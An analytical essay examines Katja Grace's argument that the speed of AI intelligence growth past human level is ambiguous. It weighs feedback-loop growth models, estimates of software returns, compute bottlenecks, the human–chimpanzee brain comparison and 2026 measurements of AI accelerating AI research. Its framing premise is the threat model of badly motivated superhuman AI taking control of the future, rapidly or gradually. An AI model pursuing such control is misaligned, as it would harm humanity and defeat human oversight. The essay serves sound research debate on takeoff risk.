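# Katja Grace's counterargument that the speed of intelligence growth is ambiguous

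## What Grace argued, and which step of the AI risk case it targets

Arguments that advanced AI could destroy humanity often rely on the claim that once AI reaches roughly human ability, it will quickly go far beyond it, leaving people little time to notice and correct a mistake. People in the field call the period of growth past human ability "takeoff". Katja Grace, whose background is in human ecology and philosophy, doubts that anyone has shown takeoff will be fast. She has led AI Impacts, a research project that breaks large questions about the future of AI into smaller ones that researchers can answer using history, surveys or data.

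Grace (2022) raises this doubt in a short section headed "Speed of intelligence growth is ambiguous". Her essay, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists sixteen apparent gaps in the usual argument for existential risk from AI ("x-risk", meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss). AI Impacts published the essay on 31 August 2022, and it appeared on 14 October on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place.

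Grace wrote the essay without first reviewing the literature. She calls it "a bunch of arguments that occur to me, not an exhaustive literature review", and she meant to read other people's arguments later, on the way to writing reference pages for AI Impacts. She uses "gap" for a hole in the argument that she doesn't know how to fill. She allows that a writer she hasn't read may already have filled it, and that she might even think it can probably be filled. She therefore has to show only that an inference lacks support, not that its conclusion is false. Overall, she considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

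### The basic case and its third step

Grace put together what she calls the basic case from conversations with people who work on AI risk and some reading. By superhuman AI she means systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. The first step is that any such system will probably have goals, because goal-seeking systems are useful and because training may produce goals unintentionally. The second is that those goals will probably be terrible by human standards, about as bad as an empty universe, because nobody knows how to specify good goals or reliably instil them in an AI system.

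The third step is about power. A set of badly motivated superhuman systems, of a scale likely to occur, could take control of the future from humans. Grace gives two ways this might happen, and the basic case needs only one of them:

- **III.1, the rapid route.** Superhuman AI destroys humanity quickly. It may simply be extraordinarily good at designing technology or at strategy, or it may gain such powers through an intelligence explosion, a cycle in which AI improves AI. Either could involve exceptional heights of intelligence, or it could turn out that highly destructive ideas lie within reach of minds only mildly better than ours.
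- **III.2, the gradual route.** Superhuman AI comes to control the future bit by bit, because greater intelligence wins it more power and resources, on average, than humans get.

Grace's section on speed bears on III.1. It casts doubt on the most familiar version of the rapid route, in which AI passes human level and is soon unimaginably far above it. Someone could accept her argument and still reach the conclusion of the basic case through III.2, which does not require anything to happen fast. Her argument also leaves part of III.1 intact. If a mind slightly better than ours could think of something catastrophic, rapid destruction would not require rapid growth in intelligence.

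### What the section says

Grace starts from the presumption that a superhuman AI seems unlikely, on its face, to be able to destroy the world rapidly, "since no other entity has ever done that". She then considers two common arguments for overcoming this presumption.

The first argument is that intelligent AI will repeatedly make more intelligent AI until AI is very intelligent. Grace answers that feedback loops vary widely in speed, and that technology already helps improve technology without explosive growth, so a confident forecast of doom needs evidence that this particular loop is fast.

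The second argument is that very small differences between the brains of humans and other apes seem to go with very large differences in performance, so any progress past human level should make AI unimaginably superhuman. Grace answers that the human advantage may lie partly in communication. She adds that if some powerful cognitive development did separate humans from chimpanzees, AI researchers would not necessarily find the same insight at the same point in their own progress.

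Grace links to her earlier list of the many other arguments people have offered for very fast growth, and says that none seemed very compelling. She knows of no strong reason to expect very fast growth at around human level, though she hears that "such arguments might exist".

The essay ends its discussion of each gap with a sketch of how the world would look if the gap mattered. In the sketch for this gap, AI systems reach roughly human level at various tasks and contribute to AI research as they do to other work. Progress speeds up about as much as it has in other technologies that feed back on themselves, and no superintelligent system appears "in minutes".

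The sketch is conditional, so it is not Grace's forecast. It also leaves out most of the interesting possibilities, such as a takeoff lasting six months, which would be very unlike the familiar feedback of other technologies but would not be over in minutes either. Grace does not say where between these extremes she expects reality to fall, and her argument does not require her to.

### Has anyone tried?

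The opening presumption is the weakest part of the section. One commenter on the essay replied that small teams, maybe even individuals, probably already have the competence to start many deadly pandemics and crop diseases at once. The commenter took the fact that nobody is doing so as strong evidence that no one with even moderate competence is trying to destroy the world. If so, the lack of success is little evidence of how hard it would be.

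This seems right, although the example of starting pandemics falls far short of killing everyone. The reply is also stronger within the basic case than outside it. Humans have a safe record largely because almost no human wants the world destroyed. According to the second step of the basic case, superhuman AI would lack this restraint, so the historical record is least useful for judging such AI.

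Grace used the presumption to put the burden of argument on those who predict rapid destruction. Without it, she still has her answers on feedback loops and on brains, which do not depend on it, and the commenter's point is no reason to think that intelligence will grow quickly.

### Three things that "speed" can mean

Much confusion in this debate comes from using one word for three different things. The first is a discontinuity, a single advance well above the past trend. The second is a high rate of growth, which can be smooth. Something that doubles every week never jumps, but it soon far exceeds everything else. The third is an early date. Human-level AI could arrive next year and then improve slowly for decades, or arrive a century from now and far surpass us within a month.

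Grace's section is about the rate of growth at around human level, not about dates, so a reader who expects human-level AI very soon can agree with all of it. Its relation to discontinuities is less straightforward, but a distinction from Garfinkel's *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020) helps clarify it. Garfinkel separates two hypotheses about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad competence of a person. "Sudden emergence" is a leap to AGI from much weaker systems. "Explosive aftermath" is a sudden transformation of AI's capabilities once AGI exists. The wiki entry *Sudden emergence* notes that people who say "hard takeoff" often don't make clear which of the two they mean.

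The feedback argument and the argument from brains, as Grace states it in 2022, are both about what happens after advanced AI emerges. A version of the argument from brains also supports sudden emergence. In that version, there may be one simple trick to being smart, and AI goes from feeble to brilliant on the day somebody finds it.

Grace had made much the same distinction a year earlier, in the 2021 podcast interview *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*. She told Filan that she tries to separate fast progress before AI becomes good enough to help a lot with building AI from fast progress after that point. Her research on discontinuities was mostly about the first period. She said a strong intelligence explosion would be such an odd event that the rarity of big jumps in other technologies would not be enough to dismiss it. But she added that for an explosion to begin suddenly, AI's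 usefulness to AI research would have to jump from slight to large. If that usefulness grows gradually, the explosion ramps up gradually too, and people get some warning.

### Where Grace stands in the takeoff debate

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea of an intelligence explosion its classic form in 1965: a machine better than any person at intellectual work could design still better machines. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the idea on a blog. Yudkowsky expected that a single AI project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world in a short time, while Hanson expected gains to spread across many contributors. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published his own account of takeoff in February 2018. In a passage that *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes, he expects AI capable of producing 50% economic growth to come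 years, "rather than months or decades", before AI capable of producing 100%. Takeoff speed matters in practice because a sudden takeoff gives little warning. On the slow path, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes it, people can test AIs slightly below human level and bring governments on board, though competition makes the outcome muddled and hard to steer. Yudkowsky and Christiano both made forecasts, while Grace, who published at the same time as Christiano, mainly reported that she was unpersuaded. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) wrote that she found none of the arguments for a sudden jump that compelling yet. Since many people who had thought about the matter disagreed, she added, "I am probably missing things."

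### The 2018 list

That post introduced the list that the 2022 essay links to, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. It measures a discontinuity by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. Computer chess, for instance, jumped ahead by a bit over five years in 2007. On measures people care about, advances worth more than about ten years looked rare, and AI Impacts had verified around five at that stage. The question then is whether AGI has some feature that makes it an exception.

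The list covers eleven proposed features. Three of them (the gap between humans and other hominids, the effect of brain size, and the intelligence explosion) address the same subjects as Grace's two arguments from 2022. Another popular one is that a finished AI system is easy to copy, so the first AGI would soon become millions. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to every computer overnight, but it only replaces a slightly worse audio player on each one. Copying can amplify a jump with another cause, but it is hard to see how it could create one.

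A better argument for sudden jumps is that smooth progress can cross a threshold. Boats may improve gradually until they can reach the next island, and then their value leaps. AI Impacts replies that spending to reach the threshold would offset most of the gain. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres per second, manufacturers would spend heavily to reach that speed, up to the point where the better gun cost nearly a hundred times as much. Value for money would then hardly jump at all. AI Impacts admits that this theory has not been tested much. It also requires that investors see the threshold coming. If they don't, nobody spends the money in advance and the jump in value can be real.

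Most entries end by naming what would make the argument stronger, which is useful and unusual in such a list. Grace concludes that none of the eleven arguments justifies giving a large discontinuity a higher probability than the "extremely low base rate for all technologies", but she considers the question open because many thoughtful people disagree. She told Filan in 2021 that she did not know of any written response, though she could easily have missed one.

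In 2022, Grace cited this list when discussing very fast growth, but the list is about jumps. AI Impacts concedes in its entry on the intelligence explosion that such an event would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last. The low base rate is therefore decent evidence against sudden emergence but only weak evidence about how steep a smooth curve could become.

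### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts later studied the base rate in much more detail in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020), which covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to book production. It measures discontinuities in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago and now stands at 800, it has gained 100 years' worth of progress in 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

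*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes ten events that each delivered more than a century of progress at once and clearly broke from the earlier trend. About 32% of the trends studied contained at least one such break. The most dramatic came from nuclear weapons. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. In 1945, nuclear weapons raised that to about 4,500 times. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is more instructive. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not fly far enough to affect the record for crossing the ocean. Once they could, the record reflected all those years of improvement in speed at once, and the crossing was about four times faster than by the best liner.

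The two AI trends in the study show no comparable jump. The rating of the best chess program had no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition had none either in 2012, when AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom, won a major contest. The image recognition result is weak evidence because it rests on only two earlier years of contest data.

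The 32% figure overstates how often technologies jump, because the researchers looked for trends likely to contain a jump. They call it a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately reports big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies, and gives a rough guess that about 4, perhaps fewer, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. As Grace pointed out to Filan, a technology is much less likely to jump at one particular level of progress, such as human level, than at some point in its history. The 38 trends averaged one large, clear break per thousand years of record.

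One of the ten events also shows how much the apparent earliness of a development depends on the curve a researcher expects. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Against a straight-line or exponential trend in the size of British warships, it came some 400 years early. But Grace noticed that warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates toward infinity at a definite date, here the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. Ships did not keep following the hyperbola, and by many measures it took about forty years for anyone to build one larger than the Great Eastern.

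## Does AI improving AI make growth fast?

The feedback argument starts from the fact that designing AI is intellectual work. Once AI does this work as well as people do, it can produce better AI. The better AI can then design a further improvement, and each round takes no longer than the last, until AI is far beyond any human.

Grace disputes only the pace of this loop, since technology already helps to improve technology. For example, engineers have used computers to design computer chips for decades without causing runaway progress. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad cites an economic review which found that semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the usual pace only because companies put vastly more labour and money into the work.

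AI Impacts gives the same answer in the intelligence explosion entry of its 2018 list, and names two findings that would make the argument strong: a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop, and a quantitative model, based on how the relevant variables relate today, that suggests very fast growth.

Such a model has to count how much of the field's total research effort AI supplies. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician, working on it. Likewise, an AI slightly better than the best human researcher is one more very good researcher in a large field. The loop becomes powerful only when AI's share of the effort is large, which depends on how many copies the available compute can run.

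### A model of the loop

Economists usually adapt a standard model of innovation. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work AI does per unit of compute. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. Software then improves at this rate:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ × A^(−β)

Here E is total research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β reflects how good ideas tend to get harder to find as the field advances.

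While humans do the research, E grows only if somebody pays for more of it. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of compute, E rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes k × A^(λ−β). Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is larger than β, meaning r = λ/β is above 1. This r is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of cumulative effort more than doubles A, which in turn more than doubles E.

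Suppose that β = 1. The table shows how long ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take.

| r | Tenth doubling, if the first takes 6 months | All ten, if the first takes 6 months | All ten, if the first takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.7 months | 35 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 60 months | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 39 months | 15 years | 30 months |

The starting rate matters as much over this range as whether r is above 1, which people tend to focus on. A loop that starts with a one-month doubling and slows down reaches a thousandfold improvement sooner than one that starts with a six-month doubling and speeds up.

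Growth could plausibly start fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of recent software progress, which came mostly from human research. They range from a 1.5-fold gain each year (doubling roughly every 20 months) for the first stage of training at small scale to a tenfold gain each year (doubling roughly every three and a half months) for the whole process. If λ is 0.7, shortening a six-month doubling to one month would take about thirteen times as much research effort. Automation could plausibly add that much, at least if companies had the compute to run it.

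One reply to Grace's essay holds that a loop of this kind ends in stagnation or explosion, never in business as usual with slightly faster growth. This is true in the very long run, since steady growth requires r to be exactly 1, but it is wrong over the period that matters here. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes six months, "stagnation" means a thousandfold improvement in fifteen years, which is slightly faster on average than Moore's law. The "explosion" at an r of 1.05 takes 52 months to produce its first ten doublings, compared with 60 months for steady growth, and few people living through it could tell the difference.

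The equation also doesn't specify how clever the AI becomes. A thousandfold gain in A might mean a thousand times as many researchers of the same ability. Concluding that it would produce an unimaginably superhuman mind requires a further assumption about how efficiency affects ability.

### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by comparing how fast some kind of software improved with how fast the effort behind it grew. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a new estimate alongside the main earlier ones. Two of the earlier estimates come from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made one, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden made the other. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made two more. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives the lowest estimate,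 and its best data was on Stockfish, a chess program.

| Estimate | Software | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
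| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | – | 1–4 |

The central estimates tend to be above 1, but most of the ranges extend well below it. Erdil and colleagues also studied other kinds of software, but those intervals are too wide to tell us much, such as 0.25 to 3.1 for linear programming. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, summarizes their results across domains as about 1.25.

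These numbers may be too high. Erdil and colleagues warn that dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of effort probably overstates r by a lot in chess, and Tadepalli calculates 1.07 the same way.

Tadepalli also drops the assumption that AI does all the research. In this version, the loop needs rapid improvement in both the efficiency of AI on tasks it can already do and the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit research, and if only the share improves, a fixed amount of compute has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published evidence, and growth kept accelerating in 49% of the runs. Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not a probability. It depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress, which is poorly measured. Growth kept accelerating in none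 of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

Cunningham and colleagues use a different method and reach a more cautious answer. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and calculate that the loop sustains itself if one extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic estimated that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which Anthropic's models gained about 16 points, which works out to 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think that estimate is too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising, so they do not rule out reaching 15% soon.

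They add that acceleration may come in spurts. AI helps most with work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster on a given chip. If that code already runs at 50% efficiency, its speed can at most double, and then overall progress is limited by the parts of the work where AI helps less.

The quantitative models that AI Impacts asked for in 2018 now exist. They do not establish that growth would be very fast, but they weaken the comparison with ordinary technology. Feedback loops very rarely come to dominate growth, whereas current estimates put the loop of AI improving AI near the threshold for doing so.

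### Would compute hold the loop back?

The estimates of r assume that research effort grows as fast as the supply of AI researchers. But AI research also needs compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If there were a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips, they would all have to share the existing ones.

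*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) allows for this in a version of the growth equation that gives thinking a weight of 0.7 in research effort and other inputs 0.3. The weights are based on labour's share of American research spending. If the other inputs stay fixed, doubling the thinking raises effort by only about 62%. Applied to the AI loop, this would raise the threshold for r from 1 to about 1.43. Of the central estimates in the table, only Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models is above that threshold.

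The penalty could be much smaller or much larger, depending on whether extra thinking can replace experiments, for example by choosing better ones or learning more from small ones. If it can, r above 1 is enough for an explosion. If researchers always need more large experiments to make use of more ideas, progress soon slows to the pace of the experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as the field advances, in which case human researchers could have set one off without AI.

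Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily compute and labour replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought much more of it per employee. This implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, where anything above 1 means that compute and labour replace each other fairly easily. Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments close to the size of the best current models instead of raw compute. Because those models kept growing, each such experiment became more expensive, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from no substitution.

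The two results support opposite conclusions, and there isn't enough data to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations and had to assume that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute each year. They admit that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong if that ratio changed.

### Thorstad's stronger claim

Thorstad goes further than Grace. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he thinks it should be uncontroversial that this is false. He argues that it is extraordinary to claim growth this fast and sustained, and that such growth would have to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas, any single bottleneck, physical limits, and the tendency of intelligence to grow more slowly than the computing power behind it. He recalls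 a 1960 model of world population that fitted the accelerating growth of the time and reached infinity in 2026, but population growth slowed.

Thorstad is at his best on earlier arguments for an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he cited the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than an average person and produced a computer, while the average person produced nothing of note. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how AI might improve quickly through more data or better hardware. Thorstad finds several of these routes plausible, but sees no reason to think the gains would be large and lasting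 enough for an explosion.

Thorstad's argument is weaker as a case that growth will be slow. Ideas get harder to find, but β already accounts for that, and growth still accelerates when r is 1.2. In his example of a bottleneck, nine-tenths of the work in a process can speed up and the rest cannot, so the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. A tenfold speedup in AI progress would still be enough to alarm most people.

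The point about computing power also depends on the choice of scale. Thorstad notes that exponential increases in compute have brought only linear gains in chess ratings. But chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten. He invites his opponents to produce a plausible measure of ability that does grow exponentially, and these odds are one.

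### What the measurements of 2026 isolate

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Tadepalli reports that, in METR's earlier figures, the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and found that abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

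This growth is very fast, but the trend does not separate the effect of AI improving AI from other causes. Each year over the same period, the leading companies roughly doubled or tripled their staff, and the world's AI computing capacity more than tripled. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons, but human researchers did much of the work of improving that software.

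Pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, shows a sharper break. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that, across 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code, loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 until then. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests an explanation that doesn't require a feedback loop. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, so when it fixed the problem, it would have been able to apply two years of human research and a stock of unused compute all at once.

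The loss data cannot rule this out, because they do not separate AI's contribution from that of money, staff or compute. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the data also leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems. Broader indices of ability show no matching break, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

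Cunningham and colleagues cite two pieces of evidence about AI doing AI research. In a comparison published by Anthropic, the company's Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers at making research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for in-house coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. These figures show AI taking over more of the work, but not how much faster research goes as a result, or how much of the models' own improvement came from extra spending and compute.

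A test of whether models could match a human-invented training method, with a fixed budget and no human help, would come closer to isolating AI's contribution. But it would measure their ability on one problem at one moment, not how quickly the loop of AI improving AI is strengthening.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure the loop of AI improving AI. METR concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's work on AI research. Outsiders cannot check this attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that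 METR found most informative.

They can, however, propose a rival explanation, as the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist did in November 2026 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that dates from 2024. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause and the company had just introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's acceleration may come from the same change in training, made a year later. A new training method should raise the pace of improvement once, while a strengthening loop of AI improving AI should keep raising it.

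If METR is right about the cause, AI is already speeding up its own development more than Grace's picture of familiar technological feedback would suggest. That would not show that the feedback loop can sustain itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks the report shows that the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He argues that a twofold speed-up from labour alone refutes the most extreme views about compute bottlenecks in the second link, but that compute could still become the limit later. He now considers it much more likely that AI research will soon be fully automated, but only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion will follow, which he still calls "far from inevitable".

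## Do small differences between brains predict a jump past human level?

The argument from brains is that if small changes to a mind can bring enormous gains in ability, human engineers could take AI far beyond human level by improving it in the usual way, without a feedback loop.

The argument has four premises:

- Human brains differ only slightly from the brains of other apes.
- Humans achieve enormously more than other apes do.
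- The greater intelligence of individual humans explains this difference in achievement.
- AI development will cross the same stretch, and continue past it, in similarly small steps.

Grace does not dispute that humans achieve far more, but her point about communication is a reason to doubt that individual intelligence explains it. She also doubts that the lesson applies to AI. Small changes to a brain may not generally produce large changes in intelligence, or may not do so at the level AI will have reached, and researchers may find any key insight well before or well after AI reaches that level.

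### How small is the difference?

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who helped develop a method for counting neurons in whole brains, found that a human brain has about 86 billion, roughly what one would expect of a primate brain its size. Estimates for chimpanzees are around 28 billion. By this measure, the human brain is an ordinary primate brain scaled up about threefold, though neuron counts can't rule out important differences in wiring.

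A factor of three is small by the standards of AI, where developers have tripled the scale of their models many times. If size is what separates humans from chimpanzees, adding hardware should make AI disproportionately better. In its 2018 list, AI Impacts replies that developers would not leave such a cheap improvement unused, so they would already be using very large amounts of hardware by the time they reached any given level of ability. A jump would happen only if the chance to add hardware appeared suddenly.

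This is a good reply to the prediction of a jump, but a weaker one to the prediction of fast growth. If every tripling of scale brought as much as the one between chimpanzees and humans, progress could be smooth and still very fast. Grace's doubt about the "relevant margin" matters because a single comparison between two species can't show how much a further tripling would bring. AI Impacts lists the quantitative relation between brain size and important skills as one of the findings that could make the argument compelling. It also notes that humans reached human-level intelligence without soon becoming far more intelligent. People usually attribute this to limits on biological hardware, which AI would not share.

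### Alice, Bob and accumulated knowledge

Elsewhere in the essay, Grace supports her point about communication by comparing Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture and electronics. Bob's power comes from intelligence, but mostly that of other people, who shared their discoveries and accumulated them over many generations. He also benefits from better coordination through things like banks and instant messaging. Grace adds that geniuses live much as everyone else does within a single society.

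If this is right, the comparison with apes confuses the intelligence of individuals with the achievements of societies. A human without any culture is much like other animals, and the enormous gap in achievement is between chimpanzees and human societies. AI systems already have language and can read much of what humans have written, so they have received most of the advantage of culture before reaching human level, and can't gain it again by becoming slightly cleverer. An AI twice as clever as any person could buy a larger share of humanity's technology, but it would not get technology twice as good.

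Grace allows for an exception. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. Adding more people who can solve a 9 doesn't help, so humanity as a whole can't solve a 10 either. The first AI to solve a 10 would surpass all of humanity at that task, even if it were only slightly better than the best mathematician. How far a slightly superhuman AI could get therefore depends on how much of the work is like this and how much can be done by combining many people's efforts.

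Her argument undermines the inference from a small gain in one mind to an immense gain in power, but it is no reason to think AI will be weak. She guesses that AI systems will be better than people at drawing on shared knowledge and at coordinating with one another, and a large enough group of them could do what a human society does.

The evidence that communication made the difference is uncertain. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* points out that a trait that sets modern humans apart may not have caused their rise. Chihuahuas are far more harmless than wolves, but nobody thinks the breed began with unusually harmless ancestors. Similarly, humans' unusual capacity to absorb knowledge from earlier generations may be partly a product of culture. Grace only needs it to be possible that communication explains much of the gap, so this uncertainty weakens the original argument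 more than hers.

### What evolution was selecting for

AI Impacts also objects, without relying on culture, that evolution selected apes for surviving and reproducing, not for physics or engineering. By that standard, it is unclear that humans are so far ahead of earlier hominids. If selection had favoured human-like achievements all along, it might have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were recognisably human-like but somewhat worse than humans at everything.

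Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, developed the same idea into an argument for gradual progress. Natural selection doesn't favor skills for benefits that come many generations later. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even if their group gains a lot. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at technology or at accumulating culture, but selection did little to favor them. Once circumstances changed and those skills became advantageous, they improved suddenly. But AI developers aim at usefulness the whole time, so Christiano expects usefulness to grow more steadily.

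Yudkowsky replied in an exchange published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He agreed that progress should look somewhat different when somebody is aiming for general ability, but he thought Christiano had drawn the wrong lesson. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet those brains could also master the chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics needed for a nuclear power plant. He argued that since evolution works by adding a few genes at a time, some small addition to an ape's brain must open up many fields at once. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the relevant brain technology but nowhere near 10% of the human impact on the world. He thought it was an argument from ignorance to set this case aside because evolution selected for other things, and then return to smooth progress as the default.

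Yudkowsky's reply shows that predicting smooth progress also requires an argument, but it is weaker as evidence for a jump in AI. Even if a small change with enormous effects exists, whether it causes a jump depends on when researchers find it and how capable their systems are by then. Yudkowsky also described another route, in which systems such as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could cover many fields by learning shallow patterns from huge amounts of data, without an ape's depth of understanding. He doubted that this route would transform the economy before somebody found the deeper kind of generality.

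AI has since become very useful through the approach he thought was shallow. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (February 2026), Liron, a career software engineer, said he now hardly looked at his own code because it was quicker to tell an AI what to change. This fits Christiano's expectation that usefulness would grow before any leap to superintelligence. It does not rule out a later leap, and Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

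In another exchange from 2021 (Christiano, Ngo and colleagues), Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky, argued that the record of other technologies is nearly irrelevant to AI with human-like generality. He compared this to standing in a bookshop, where it doesn't matter that most shops don't sell books. In his view, someone building a mind like a human's is building the one kind of thing known to have taken over the world. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that he saw no reason to treat the brain as a different kind of thing from existing neural networks. Without one, he would start from the rate at which other technologies have had sudden, large effects, which he put at about 5%.

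### Could researchers miss a simple idea for years?

Grace's objection about timing can count for or against a jump at human level. If researchers find the key insight while their systems are still weak, it produces no jump at human level. If they find it late, the jump could be larger than the one in human evolution, because they could immediately apply the insight with all the compute they had accumulated.

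*Continuing the takeoffs debate* takes the second possibility seriously, giving only 30% confidence to the claim that humans will continually pursue every simple, powerful change to their AI systems. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after an influential book described their limitations. Modern developers also leave most of the design to an automatic training process they poorly understand, and they may train for whatever is easy to measure and hope that other abilities follow. Their training could then overlook a useful ability for much the same reasons that evolution did.

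The essay also describes how a sudden gain could come from gradual improvement. It cites work by Lewis and Laland in which the value of culture rises steeply with the accuracy of copying. If learners copy a skill correctly 95% of the time instead of 90%, half as many attempts fail, so the skill survives about twice as many handovers. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture far more valuable. Software can already copy knowledge almost perfectly, so AI has passed this threshold. But in any long task where a single mistake ruins the result, halving the error rate at each step likewise doubles how far an AI can get.

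Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute who studies brain-like AI, makes the most detailed recent case for a late discovery. He argued in 2025 that the human cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm. The design for the whole brain has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes, and little of it changed after humans split from chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets without any further change to this design. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple core of intelligence, which today's language models lack and researchers have yet to find.

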